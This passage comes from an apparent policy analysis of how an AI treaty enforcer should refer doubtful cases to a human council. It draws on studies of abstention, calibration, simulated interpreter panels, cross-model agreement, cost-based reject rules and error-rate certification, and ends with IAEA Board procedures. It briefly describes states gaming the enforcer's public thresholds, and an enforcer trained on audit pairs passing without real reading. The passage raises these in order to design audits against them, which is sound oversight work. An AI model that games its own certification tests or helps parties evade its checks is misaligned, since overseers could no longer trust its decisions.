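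Demir ran a small version of this comparison on CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from American court opinions. In each passage a court cites an earlier case, and the test hides the description of that case's holding (what the earlier court decided). The model must pick the hidden holding from five candidates. Demir replaced the right holding in some items with a similar one from another case, and added a sixth option stating that none of the holdings fits. In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. Where the right holding was missing, the model picked a wrong one 60 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91.

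GPT-6 Luna's calibration error in the pilot was 0.29. Two "decision models", products built on language models that return a probability for each option and write no text, scored 0.07 and 0.08 on the same items. TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026, and trains it so that its probabilities match outcomes. An enforcer could use such a model to estimate its own uncertainty. However, Demir cites an audit which found that Jev's confidence can stay high even when the question contains nothing that bears on the answer. Demir also cites a study in which the calibration of such models changed with the wording.

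Stated confidence also had some value in the pilot. When Demir treated every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 as an abstention, GPT-6 Luna's wrong picks fell to about the same level as with a check by a decision model. But finding the right cut-off requires questions with known answers, and a new treaty has few of those.

### Offering "the text does not settle this"

An enforcer's designers could add a third answer to "breach" and "no breach", that the text does not settle the question, and refer every case in which the model picks it. Demir's main experiment is the closest test of whether models would use this answer. It covered 5,314 items, 1,670 of which had no correct holding, and compared four decision models with six generative models, the ordinary kind that answer in text.

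When no holding was right, the generative models still picked one in between 38 per cent of items, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 86 per cent, for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The decision models ranged from 30 per cent for Jev to 61 per cent for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. But Jev also needlessly declined to answer 26 per cent of the items that did have a right holding, whereas every generative model declined fewer than 8 per cent of those. Perplexity's pplx-decider, another decision model, needlessly declined only 2 per cent but picked a wrong holding in 57 per cent of the items where none was right.

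Needless abstentions would soon send a council more cases than it could hear. If an enforcer with 10,000 questions a year declined clear ones as often as Jev did, the council would receive about 2,600 cases but might be able to hear only 100. The real figure would probably be lower, since most of the enforcer's questions are easier than telling apart five similar holdings.

Demir tested small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and ran the generative ones at the lowest reasoning setting each offered above none. Larger models with more time to reason might do better, but AbstentionBench, a comparison across twenty datasets that Demir cites, found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. A plausible explanation, which Demir takes from work by Kalai and others, is that training and testing usually reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting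 doubt. If that is right, the parties could get a more cautious enforcer by changing how they score it in training.

Recognizing that the right answer is missing is also a different task from recognizing that a clause is ambiguous. In CaseHOLD, all the listed holdings could be wrong. In the four-run case, both readings are defensible, and the enforcer has to notice that neither is clearly better. A model might be good at one task and poor at the other, and Demir's figures measure only how well models recognize missing answers.

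### Rewording the question

Another way to detect doubt is to ask the same question in several ways and see whether the answer changes. The enforcer could ask whether the four jobs count as one run, then whether they count as four separate runs, then present both options in reverse order. If 12 of 20 wordings produce "one run" and 8 produce "four runs", the reading is uncertain. The wordings have to be neutral, which rules out questions like "When did the developer resume its run?" because it assumes there was only one.

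In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a navigation system counts as a car "accessory", and asked whether ordinary speakers of English would understand the policy to cover the loss. They worded each question in nine ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some added a "not". Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment in all nine versions. When Llama-70B was asked whether it agreed with a statement, negating the statement changed its rate of "covered" judgments by about 45 percentage points.

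The result is less damning than it looks. One of the nine forms asked whether the model disagreed that somebody was not covered, which people also find hard to follow. But when Purushothama and colleagues dropped the four forms that caused the most trouble, the answers were still unanimous for only a third of the items. Most of the models were also small, and several had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4, the strongest, was far steadier than the rest, giving the same judgment in at least eight of the nine forms for 68 of the 138 disputes. But it is an old model now, and the study doesn't show how a current one would do.

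When rewording a question changes the model's answer, the clause may be ambiguous or the model may have misread the grammar. An enforcer built on GPT-4 that referred every case where two or more wordings produced a minority answer would have sent about half of these disputes to the council, including many that people found easy. Designers can separate the two causes by running the same rewordings on cases that everyone agrees are clear. If the model's answers change there too, the changes are weak evidence that the treaty is ambiguous. The parties should also fix the set of wordings before any dispute arises, because whoever chooses the wording can often determine the answer.

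Content moderators have already used this method. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a system in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts differ, the system marks the post as borderline and sends it to people, who may also redraft the policy. An enforcer could do the same with paraphrases of a treaty clause, though lawyers would have to check that each paraphrase preserved the meaning.

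### Simulating a panel of interpreters

One way to test whether a clause is ambiguous is to show it to several lawyers and count how many agree. The panel method imitates this with one model. In Jung and colleagues' version, the tester collects a few past judgments from each of several people. The tester shows the model one person's judgments as examples, asks the new question and records the probability the model gives to each answer. The tester repeats this for each person, then averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the highest average is the panel's answer, and that average is its confidence.

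In the treaty example, the enforcer might have records from five lawyers, each of whom had decided five practice disputes about other clauses. It would ask the model five times whether the jobs count as one run, each time with a different lawyer's decisions as examples. For comparison, it could ask in the same way about a second case, in which a single job stopped during a power cut and resumed an hour later. Each number below is an invented probability that the jobs, or the two halves of the interrupted job, count as one run.

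| Simulated interpreter | Four jobs started weeks apart | One job resumed after a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.97 |

If the parties wanted a human decision whenever confidence fell below 0.90, the enforcer would decide the power-cut case itself and refer the four-run case. It should keep the individual figures as well as the average. If all five interpreters had given 0.56, the average would be the same as in the table, but every simulated lawyer would have found the clause unclear. In the table, A is fairly sure of one reading and E is fairly sure of the other, so the file for the council could explain why they disagree. For instance, A's past decisions might favour a treaty's purpose, while E's might favour the everyday use of its words.

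The method greatly improved calibration in Jung and colleagues' tests. With five simulated people and five examples each, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error fell from about 0.22 to 0.095 on chatbot answers and from about 0.19 to 0.039 on summaries of online posts. For Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, the error on chatbot answers was 0.37 using its answer probabilities and 0.075 using the simulated panel. Mistral-7B still performed no better than other weak models, but its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

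They then had a chain of three models, from cheap to expensive, decide only the pairs on which a model was confident enough, with cut-offs chosen by a statistical procedure. On the summaries, the target was 90 per cent agreement with people. The system decided 56 per cent of the pairs and reached the target in 91 per cent of 1,000 runs, each with a different random split of the data. On a second set of chatbot conversations, with a target of 85 per cent, it decided 63 per cent of the pairs and again reached the target in 91 per cent of runs. Both results were within the procedure's design limit, which allowed it to miss the target one time in ten. Treating GPT-4's confidence as its actual chance of agreeing with people reached the target in 42 per cent of runs on the summaries and almost never on the conversations.

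Jung and colleagues also asked several people to judge the conversations again and checked how far they agreed. On average, 90 per cent of people sided with the majority on pairs that the system had judged, and 82 per cent did on pairs that it had declined to judge. The system was therefore declining the cases that people found more debatable. This finding matters more for treaties, because an enforcer has to do the same. The gap is modest, though, and many of the declined pairs must have been fairly clear to people.

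The simulated people probably do not account for most of the improvement. Jung and colleagues also gave GPT-4-turbo the same examples with the judgments assigned at random, so that they represented nobody's views. The calibration error on chatbot answers still fell to 0.113, which is about 85 per cent of the full improvement. On summaries, the random version achieved about 75 per cent. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking several times with varied examples and averaging the results. An enforcer can still use the confidence estimate, but it should not tell the council that a simulated Brazilian jurist would dissent.

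A version of the method that used only majority judgments, with no record of individual views, did nearly as well as the full one, so a treaty council that publishes rulings without dissents could still supply the examples. The larger uncertainty is whether these results carry over from judging chatbot answers to judging treaties, where examples are few, arguments are long, and one side wants the machine to be wrong.

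### Comparing different models

A simulated panel uses one model, so all its members are prone to the same errors. An enforcer can instead put the question to models from different companies and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Demir tried the simplest form of this, accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option. Wrong answers fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of items, while right answers barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.0 per cent. The share of items that went to a person although the right holding was available rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. The second model added about 1 per cent to the cost. The method helped because the two models often fail on different items.

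The best evidence in favour of machine interpretation also comes from a comparison of several models. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to work out from the rest of the document how the hidden clause would resolve a dispute. They then marked the answers against the clause. On three contracts, 465 members of the public were right 55 per cent of the time and 48 lawyers and judges 59 per cent. Six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 88 per cent. On another 119 contracts, mostly filed in 2026, the same six averaged 87 per cent. These models were much stronger than those in *Prompting from the bench*, and the tasks also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. However, the older study doesn't prove that models can't read legal documents.

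The six models were more reliable when they agreed. All six were right on 87 of the 119 contracts, and on 2 others all six chose the same wrong answer. A system that acted only on unanimous answers would have decided 89 contracts, or 75 per cent, and been right on 98 per cent of them. On the other 30 contracts, where the models disagreed, a single model's answer was right only about 57 per cent of the time. An enforcer with that record would have good reason to refer the contracts on which its models disagreed.

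Arbel and Hoffman also found that all six models were wrong on the same five contracts. If the models had erred independently at the average rate, and every contract had been equally hard, the chance of all six getting even one contract wrong would have been about 1 in 2,000. The hidden clause in each of the five contracts seems to have reversed a usual commercial rule. One licence, for example, let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. Across all 119 contracts, the models were right 94 per cent of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual rule and 60 per cent when it didn't. Arbel and Hoffman used a model to sort the clauses into these groups, so the figures are only suggestive. Demir reports a similar case, in which all six generative models picked the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models correctly said that none fitted.

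Adding a seventh or eighth similar model would do little about this. A treaty on AI is likely to contain rules with few precedents, and models trained on the same older treaties may all default to the familiar rule. The second opinion is more useful if it comes from a system built or trained differently, as the decision model was in Demir's test.

### When no answer was ever agreed

Arbel and Hoffman tested whether models can recover something that the parties had settled. They accept that the method reveals little about points on which the parties disagreed. They call it a true gap when a contract is silent because the two sides gave up arguing, since there is then no shared intention to find. They argue that true gaps are rarer in contracts than scholars have assumed. True gaps are probably more common in treaties, which contain deliberately vague phrases. High accuracy on hidden clauses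 is a reason to let the enforcer decide more of the cases where the rest of the treaty points to an answer, but not to let it decide what "severely interfere" means when the negotiators couldn't.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise a broader objection, which they call "ambiguity collapse". When a model is given a term with several legitimate meanings, it returns just one, bypassing the argument through which people would normally settle the meaning. Their legal example is an American insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", in which Judge Kevin Newsom consulted chatbots about the word's ordinary meaning. Depending on the prompt, a model could answer that the trampoline counts or that it doesn't, with a tidy explanation either way. A reader who saw only one answer would not learn that "landscaping" could mean making a garden attractive, maintaining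 it, or altering the land in any way. The case depended on which of these the policy meant.

Most critics of such uses say that the models are unreliable, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that a reliable model would not solve the problem, because relying on it assumes one correct answer. They regard agreement between models as potentially worse than disagreement, since it can make a contested reading look like the only one. They cite an experiment in which several models applied written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its models, and disagreed in 85 per cent of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. The researchers who ran the experiment treated this as inconsistency to remove, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat it as a sign that reasonable people disagree.

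Their paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often the collapse occurs. Referral also addresses much of the objection, because the enforcer looks for disagreement and sends contested cases to people who must give reasons. The objection still applies to cases the enforcer decides itself. If it is 92 per cent confident and reports only a breach, its report omits the remaining 8 per cent of doubt. In every decision that depends on a disputed term, it could instead record the strongest competing reading and the probability it gave that reading. The losing state would then know what to argue if it asked for a referral.

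### What an audit would have to look for

An enforcer can still be confident about a clause on which qualified lawyers are split. In one insurance dispute described by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-4's probability for "covered" exceeded its probability for "not covered" by 0.85, but only 17 per cent of the people who had read the same case thought the loss was covered. Those people were members of the public, which was the right comparison for a question about ordinary meaning, but a treaty enforcer would need to match people trained in international law.

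This failure produces no warning, and sending the council a random sample of confident decisions would reveal it only slowly, because the council will agree with the enforcer about half the time even on a clause that splits lawyers evenly. Auditors would learn more from each case by giving the clause and the agreed facts to ten treaty lawyers from different legal traditions, who would answer separately and without seeing the enforcer's reading. Suppose the auditors did this for 100 decisions that the enforcer had made with at least 95 per cent confidence. If nine or ten lawyers agreed with the enforcer in nearly every case, its confidence would be justified. If the lawyers split six to four or five to five in 15 cases, the enforcer would be missing contested clauses, and the auditors could check whether those cases had something in common, such as an engineering term that also has an everyday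 meaning.

When models trained on similar text agree on a wrong answer, the enforcer's own records still look excellent, with high confidence, unanimous decisions and few cases sent to the council. The auditors must so check unanimous decisions against human judgments and record which wrong answer each model gave. The same wrong answer from every model on the same kind of clause suggests a shared bias, because independent mistakes would be scattered over different cases and answers.

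Auditors can also look for shared habits before any real case arises, by writing test clauses in pairs. Under one version of the treaty, a restarted job might begin a new run, and under the other it might continue the old one, so the same facts would have opposite right answers. A model that gives one answer to both has relied on how such treaties are usually written. Arbel and Hoffman did something similar when they rewrote their contracts to favour the other side, and the models' predictions changed with the text. But when they supplied only the contracts' titles, the models still scored 68 per cent, so general expectations can explain much of a good result. Each side could write half of the treaty's test pairs and keep them secret until the audit, because an enforcer trained on the pairs would pass whether or not it read new clauses carefully.

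## Setting the threshold for referral

An enforcer that is 90 per cent sure the four jobs were one run still has to choose between recording a breach and asking the council. The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how burdensome a referral would be.

### The cost of an error and the cost of a referral

Engineers faced the same choice when they built machines to read printed characters, because a machine could either guess at a smudged character or reject it. Chow (1957) gave numerical weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the design with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate.

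The rule is simplest when every error costs the same. If the enforcer decides a case, the expected cost is the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of an error. If it refers the case, the parties pay for the council's time and put up with the delay. Assuming for now that the council is always right, the enforcer should refer when

chance of error > cost of a referral ÷ cost of an error

If the parties rate the harm of an error at 100 and the burden of a referral at 5, the enforcer should refer a case whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so the parties can use any unit.

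*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question. If rejecting a case is a fifth as bad as making an error, the machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80 per cent, answers no when it is below 20 per cent, and rejects everything in between. The answer is the same whether the probability is 88 or 96 per cent, so an enforcer's estimates need to be accurate mainly near the two cut-offs.

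Under a treaty, a wrongful sanction and a missed breach do different amounts of harm. Suppose the parties rate the harm of a wrongful sanction at 200, a missed breach at 50 and a referral at 5. If p is the probability of a breach, a sanction has an expected harm of 200 × (1 − p), because it does harm only if the state is innocent. Clearing the state has an expected harm of 50 × p. The enforcer picks whichever of sanction, clearance and referral has the lowest expected harm.

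| Probability of breach | Sanction | Clear | Refer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 2.5 | 5 | Clear |
| 56% | 88 | 28 | 5 | Refer |
| 97% | 6 | 48.5 | 5 | Refer |
| 99% | 2 | 49.5 | 5 | Sanction |

A sanction has a lower expected loss than a referral when 200 × (1 − p) is less than 5, where p is the probability of breach, so p must be above 97.5 per cent. Clearing the state has a lower expected loss than a referral when 50 × p is less than 5, so p must be below 10 per cent. The enforcer refers everything between these two figures. The simulated panel gave 56 per cent for the four-run case, well inside this range. It gave 97 per cent for the job interrupted by a power cut, so if that job exceeded the cap, the enforcer would have to refer it too, though only narrowly.

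Without a council, the enforcer would sanction above 80 per cent and clear below it. Its expected cost would peak at 80 per cent, where either decision has an expected cost of 40, so a referral that cost more than 40 would never be worthwhile.

The band also depends on the penalty and on whether a ruling would settle later cases. If the only sanction is a warning, and a wrongful warning costs 10, the enforcer can issue one whenever the probability of breach is above 50 per cent. If a ruling would settle many later cases, and that benefit lowers the net cost of a referral from 5 to 1, the enforcer should refer every case in which the probability of breach is between 2 and 99.5 per cent.

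Suppose that 3 per cent of the enforcer's 10,000 questions fall between 10 and 97.5 per cent. It then refers 300 cases a year, or about six a week, and decides the rest itself. The referrals cost 1,500. If the 300 cases were spread evenly across the band and the enforcer decided them itself, they would cost an average of 22.5 each, or 6,750 in total.

### When the council can be wrong

These figures assume that the council never errs, but if the treaty text remains the standard, the council can misread it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states more generally that asking an expert is worthwhile only when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee.

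Suppose the council gives the wrong answer in 5 per cent of cases, whether or not the state is guilty. The expected loss from a referral is then 5 + 0.05 × [50p + 200 × (1 − p)], and the band shrinks to between 26 and 96 per cent. If the council is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the band runs from 38 to 95 per cent.

The lower edge moves much further than the upper one. A state that is probably innocent has little to gain from a referral, and a fallible council might wrongly sanction it, which is the most serious error. But many governments would object to an enforcer that cleared a state with a one-in-three chance of being in breach. They could treat missed breaches as more serious, or make the council less likely to sanction an innocent state by requiring stronger agreement for a finding of breach. Either change would bring the lower edge back down.

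### Certifying a threshold on decided cases

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Suppose an enforcer reports a 98 per cent chance of breach in cases where the true figure is 90 per cent. It will calculate the expected cost of each sanction as 4 when it is really 20, and so impose sanctions in cases it could have referred at a cost of 5. Language models are often overconfident by this much or more, so the parties should test any threshold against cases that people have already decided.

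Jung and colleagues used a procedure for chatbot answers that would also work here. Testers collect decided cases, hide the outcomes, and record the enforcer's answer and confidence in each. They begin with the strictest threshold, such as 99 per cent confidence, and count the enforcer's errors among the cases that meet it. They then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, because the enforcer could make few errors in a few hundred cases by luck. At the 95 per cent confidence level, this bound is the highest error rate that would still produce so few errors at least one time in twenty. If the bound is below the target error rate, they loosen the threshold and repeat the test. They stop when the bound exceeds the target, and keep the last threshold that met it.

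The numbers below are invented, for a target error rate of 2 per cent.

| Confidence required | Cases that pass | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 97% | 320 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 420 | 3 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 500 | 7 | 1.4% | 2.6% |

The testers would choose the 95 per cent threshold. At 90 per cent the enforcer's observed error rate is still below the target, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6 per cent. The fixed order also matters, because if the testers tried dozens of thresholds and kept whichever looked best, they would probably pick one that had done well by chance.

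A strict error-rate target takes many cases to certify, even if the enforcer makes no mistakes. Certifying an error rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 decided cases without an error, because an enforcer with a true error rate of 1 per cent would have just under a 5 per cent chance (0.99^299) of getting them all right. With one error it takes 473 cases, and with two it takes 628. A target of 5 per cent takes only 59 cases without an error.

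Only cases that the enforcer would have decided itself count towards the 299. This excludes the council's ordinary rulings, which concern cases the enforcer found too doubtful to decide. Somebody therefore has to pay the council, or a panel of equally qualified lawyers, to decide several hundred cases that the enforcer considers clear.

### How much a certified system can decide

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this kind of certificate on models that check other models' answers to factual questions. When the checking model is unsure from memory, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if it is still unsure. The study used four small checking models, two answering models, and 2,000 questions from each of four collections. Each random split used half of the questions to set the thresholds and half to test them. The average error rate over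 100 splits was at or below the target for all 32 combinations of checking model, answering model and collection.

Lowering the target error rate greatly reduced the share of questions the model decided. When Qwen3-14B checked the answers of Qwen3-8B, it decided between 81 and 100 per cent of the questions at a target of 20 per cent, depending on the collection, and between 0 and 21 per cent at a target of 5 per cent. A treaty would probably need a target below 5 per cent. Stronger models would decide more, but states should expect the first certified enforcer to refer far more than 3 per cent of its cases.

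Much of the gain from giving Qwen3-8B search results came from the new prompt that accompanied them. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining several facts, the model could decide 5 per cent of cases from memory at the 20 per cent target, 7 per cent if it reviewed its own verdict, and 74 per cent with search results. When Badshah and colleagues gave it the same search prompt with no results in it, it could still decide 57 per cent. Designers who let an enforcer consult the negotiating records should run the same comparison with the records left blank.

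The certificate also held after some change in the evidence. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches on two of the collections about three months later and got many different pages, but the old thresholds still met their targets. They caution that a change to the task or to either model requires new calibration. An enforcer would therefore need a new certificate after every update to its model.

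The number of decided cases also affects coverage. On HotpotQA at the 20 per cent target, Qwen3-8B could decide 55 per cent of the questions when calibrated on 200 cases, and 74 per cent when calibrated on 1,000. These figures come from searching many pairs of thresholds, one for memory and one for web evidence, and picking the pair with the highest coverage. The guarantee covers a pair chosen in advance, so this search weakens it. A strict correction for the search cut coverage from 74 to 30 per cent. On TriviaQA, an easier collection, it cut coverage from 63 to 1 per cent at the 10 per cent target. The uncorrected thresholds still met their targets in the tests, and the correction is stricter than necessary, but a state under sanction could reasonably ask for a threshold with a proven guarantee. Testing thresholds in a fixed order, as Jung and colleagues did, avoids most of the loss in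 coverage.

### Rare outcomes

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) shows what happens in legal prediction when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Saka had systems predict, from the facts of 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases, whether the Court found a violation. Saka, who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, began the study to test a popular proposal for improving such predictions by combining several mathematical methods of weighing evidence.

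The combination did not improve the predictions. On a sample of 200 cases, GPT-5.5 alone had an 85 per cent chance of ranking a random violation above a random non-violation. The combination lowered that to 78 per cent. A program that only tracked word frequencies scored 83 per cent. The combination also raised the calibration error of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.16 to 0.46. The formula assumed that 90 per cent of cases were violations, as in the training data, but only half of the sample were. An enforcer could make the same mistake if its designers trained it on famous disputes, most of which ended in a finding of breach, and then used it on routine declarations.

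Saka had more success with referral after removing the worst of the methods, recalibrating the scores and setting a separate threshold for each outcome. With a 95 per cent accuracy target, the tuned system decided 14 per cent of the cases and was right on 96.8 per cent of those. An untuned version decided 29 per cent and was right on 85.9 per cent. Wrong decisions that no person would have reviewed fell from 3.8 to 0.5 per cent of all cases. These results provide little evidence about language models, because Saka had them score only the sample of 200, and the figures for the full set are based on word frequencies. The untuned version was also a weak comparison, because about 90 per cent of the cases were violations and a system that always answered "violation" would have been more accurate.

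The certificate did not hold for non-violations, the rarer outcome, of which the whole set contained only about 100. The system was designed to miss its accuracy target in no more than 5 per cent of the random splits of the data. It missed in 1.5 per cent for violations but in 46 per cent for non-violations. Saka concludes that certifying the rarer outcome would take more cases or a looser target.

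Breaches of a treaty would probably be rare. If 50 of the 10,000 questions a year concern real breaches, an enforcer that cleared everyone would have an error rate of 0.5 per cent and would pass a 1 per cent test. The parties should therefore certify sanctions and clearances separately. But if the enforcer were confident enough to sanction in only 30 cases a year, it would take about ten years to collect the 299 cases needed to test its sanctions.

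### Why a certificate may not hold under a treaty

The parties could get cases sooner by having lawyers decide invented ones or having the council rule on hypothetical disputes. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) finds that developers can train a good referral system with substantially fewer expert answers than usual. But proving that a system works is harder than training it with few answers, and the 299-case calculation applies however the developers trained it. Invented cases may also be easier than real ones, because the people who write them have no reason to hide awkward facts.

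The calculation assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but treaty cases change as the technology does. For example, a certificate based on training runs in single data centres proves little about runs spread across ten companies' computers. One response is to refer any case that looks unlike everything in the test set, even if the enforcer is confident about it.

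The parties will also change their behaviour in response to the threshold. Suppose developers split a run in an unusual way in 1 per cent of cases, and the enforcer wrongly clears one in five of these. Those mistakes add 0.2 percentage points to its overall error rate. If developers notice and begin to split a fifth of all runs this way, the mistakes add 4 points, even though the model and the threshold have not changed. A certificate should therefore expire after a fixed period, and random checks of confident decisions should continue until then. A sudden rise in one type of cleared case is a reason to test that type separately.

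An average can also hide errors that fall mostly on one party. Suppose the enforcer decides 9,700 questions and gets 48 wrong, a rate of about 0.5 per cent. If 40 of those errors concern a state with only 400 questions, that state's error rate is 10 per cent. This could happen without any intent to discriminate, for example if the state's developers keep their logs in a language the model reads poorly. Certifying an error rate below 1 per cent separately for each of 20 parties would take at least 5,980 decided cases. Certifying a rate below 5 per cent would take at least 1,180, which is still a lot but would usually expose an error rate of 10 per cent.

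The parties should treat a certificate as a minimum condition for letting the enforcer act alone. It can justify automatic clearances fairly early, because clear cases are plentiful and mistakes are usually reversible. The parties should not allow automatic sanctions until there are enough decided breaches to test them. Until then, the enforcer should refer every case in which it would impose a serious penalty.

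### When the council can't hear every case

If the council can hear only 100 of the 300 cases referred each year in the worked example, it should hear those in which a decision by machine would cost the most. If the cases are spread evenly across the band, the enforcer can select them by acting as if a referral cost about 28 instead of 5. It would then refer only cases in which it put the probability of breach between 57 and 86 per cent. It would clear some states that it thought slightly more likely than not to be in breach, and sanction some that had a 14 per cent chance of being innocent. Each extra case the council could hear would save the parties about 23, more than four times the cost of the hearing. This is a strong argument for funding more panels before narrowing the band.

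*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best policy when referred questions wait in a queue. Each referral takes up experts' time and delays every question behind it. The system should therefore refer a question only when the expected harm from a machine error outweighs the combined burden of the review and the delay. This threshold rises with the backlog, so the system decides more of the doubtful questions itself when the queue is long.

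The system in their model also has to learn how reliable the machine's confidence is, and it learns only from the questions it refers, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. If a type of answer looks reliable after a few lucky reviews, the system stops referring it and gets no more reviews that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far make plausible. Their system refers more questions at first and fewer as evidence builds up, while still taking account of the queue.

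They tested the method in simulations built from small Qwen models' answers to mathematics and medical questions, using agreement among 20 answers as the measure of confidence. On the medical questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79 per cent of the time. A system that treated the agreement score as the probability of being right lost 20 to 65 times as much as their best method, with losses measured relative to a policy given the true accuracy. On the mathematics questions, where the score was more informative, such a system did about as well as the basic version of their method. An enforcer's designers won't know in advance how informative its confidence score will be, so a new enforcer should start by referring too many cases.

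A threshold that moves with the backlog may suit a help desk better than a treaty. If two developers split their runs the same way, one might get a hearing in March while the enforcer sanctions the other in June because the council is busy. A party could also file weak requests to fill the queue before doing something questionable. The model assumes that the experts are always right and that every error is equally serious, but neither would be true of treaty disputes. The parties could let the backlog affect warnings and other small matters while keeping the threshold for serious sanctions fixed. States would then wait longer for a ruling on a serious sanction, but they would all have the same right to one.

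### Who sets the costs, and whether to publish them

The figures of 200, 50 and 5 are a political judgment. They mean that one wrongful sanction is as bad as four missed breaches, and a state that fears its rival's cheating more than its own punishment would disagree. Empirical studies can't settle that disagreement. Even for legal research, where mistakes are common and visible, Demir is aware of no study that has measured the harm of citing the wrong case against the cost of a needless check. Demir uses ratios of 1, 5 and 10 only as illustrations.

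If the treaty doesn't set the costs, the engineers who configure the enforcer will, perhaps without realising it. Any threshold implies a set of costs, and *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for calculating them from two thresholds. In the simple version used here, a rule to sanction above 99 per cent and clear below 10 per cent makes a wrongful sanction as costly as 100 referrals and a missed breach as costly as 10. Negotiators who are reluctant to assign costs to errors could agree on thresholds first, then decide whether they can defend the implied costs.

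Another approach is to cap the number of referrals. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes that, when error costs are unknown, a system should have a limit on how often it may abstain. Governments may find a cap easier to agree on than a cost per referral, since it looks like an ordinary budget decision. But a cap also implies a cost per referral. In the example above, limiting the council to 100 cases had the same effect as raising that cost to 28.

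The parties, not the council, should set the weights for errors and referrals, because the council could use them to enlarge its own role or reduce its workload. The weights should go in an annex that the parties can revise every few years. States will find it easiest to agree before the first dispute, while none of them knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. If they still disagree, they can refer every case that any of them would refer. Suppose two states both assign 5 to a referral, but one assigns 200 to a wrongful sanction and 50 to a missed breach, while the other assigns 50 and 200. The first would sanction when the probability of a breach is above 97.5 per cent and clear when it is below 10 per cent. The second would sanction above 90 per cent and clear below 2.5 per cent. An enforcer that sanctioned only above 97.5 per cent and cleared only below 2.5 per cent would give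 each state the limit it wanted on the error it feared most, but would refer more cases than either state's own thresholds would.

If the thresholds are public, a state may try to design conduct that scores 9 per cent when the enforcer clears everything below 10. But the threshold is of little use without the score, and a state with access to a copy of the enforcer could discover both by testing. Secrecy would therefore mainly hurt the states with the fewest technical resources. It would also make it hard to show that the enforcer should have referred a case, or that it had treated two states differently. It is better to publish the costs, the thresholds and the test results, and to keep secret the enforcer's scores in pending cases and the method for choosing which cleared cases people will check. A state that aimed for 9 per cent would then still risk a human review.

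## Choosing who decides: the IAEA Board of Governors and its alternatives

A referral threshold determines how many cases leave the enforcer, but not who receives them. In arms control, states have usually reserved the most serious cases for a board of governments rather than judges. The board with the longest record is the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. IAEA inspectors do the routine work that an AI enforcer would do under an AI treaty, and the Board receives the cases they cannot resolve.

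### From the inspector to the Security Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and requires each of these states to sign a safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the agency's founding treaty, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

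If the state does not correct the problem, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials. Heavier pressure has to come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it.

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for safeguards agreements and adds two powers for the Board. Under paragraph 18, the Board can tell a state to act without delay if this is "essential and urgent" for verification, even while a legal dispute is pending. Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state if the agency cannot rule out a "diversion" of nuclear material to weapons, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

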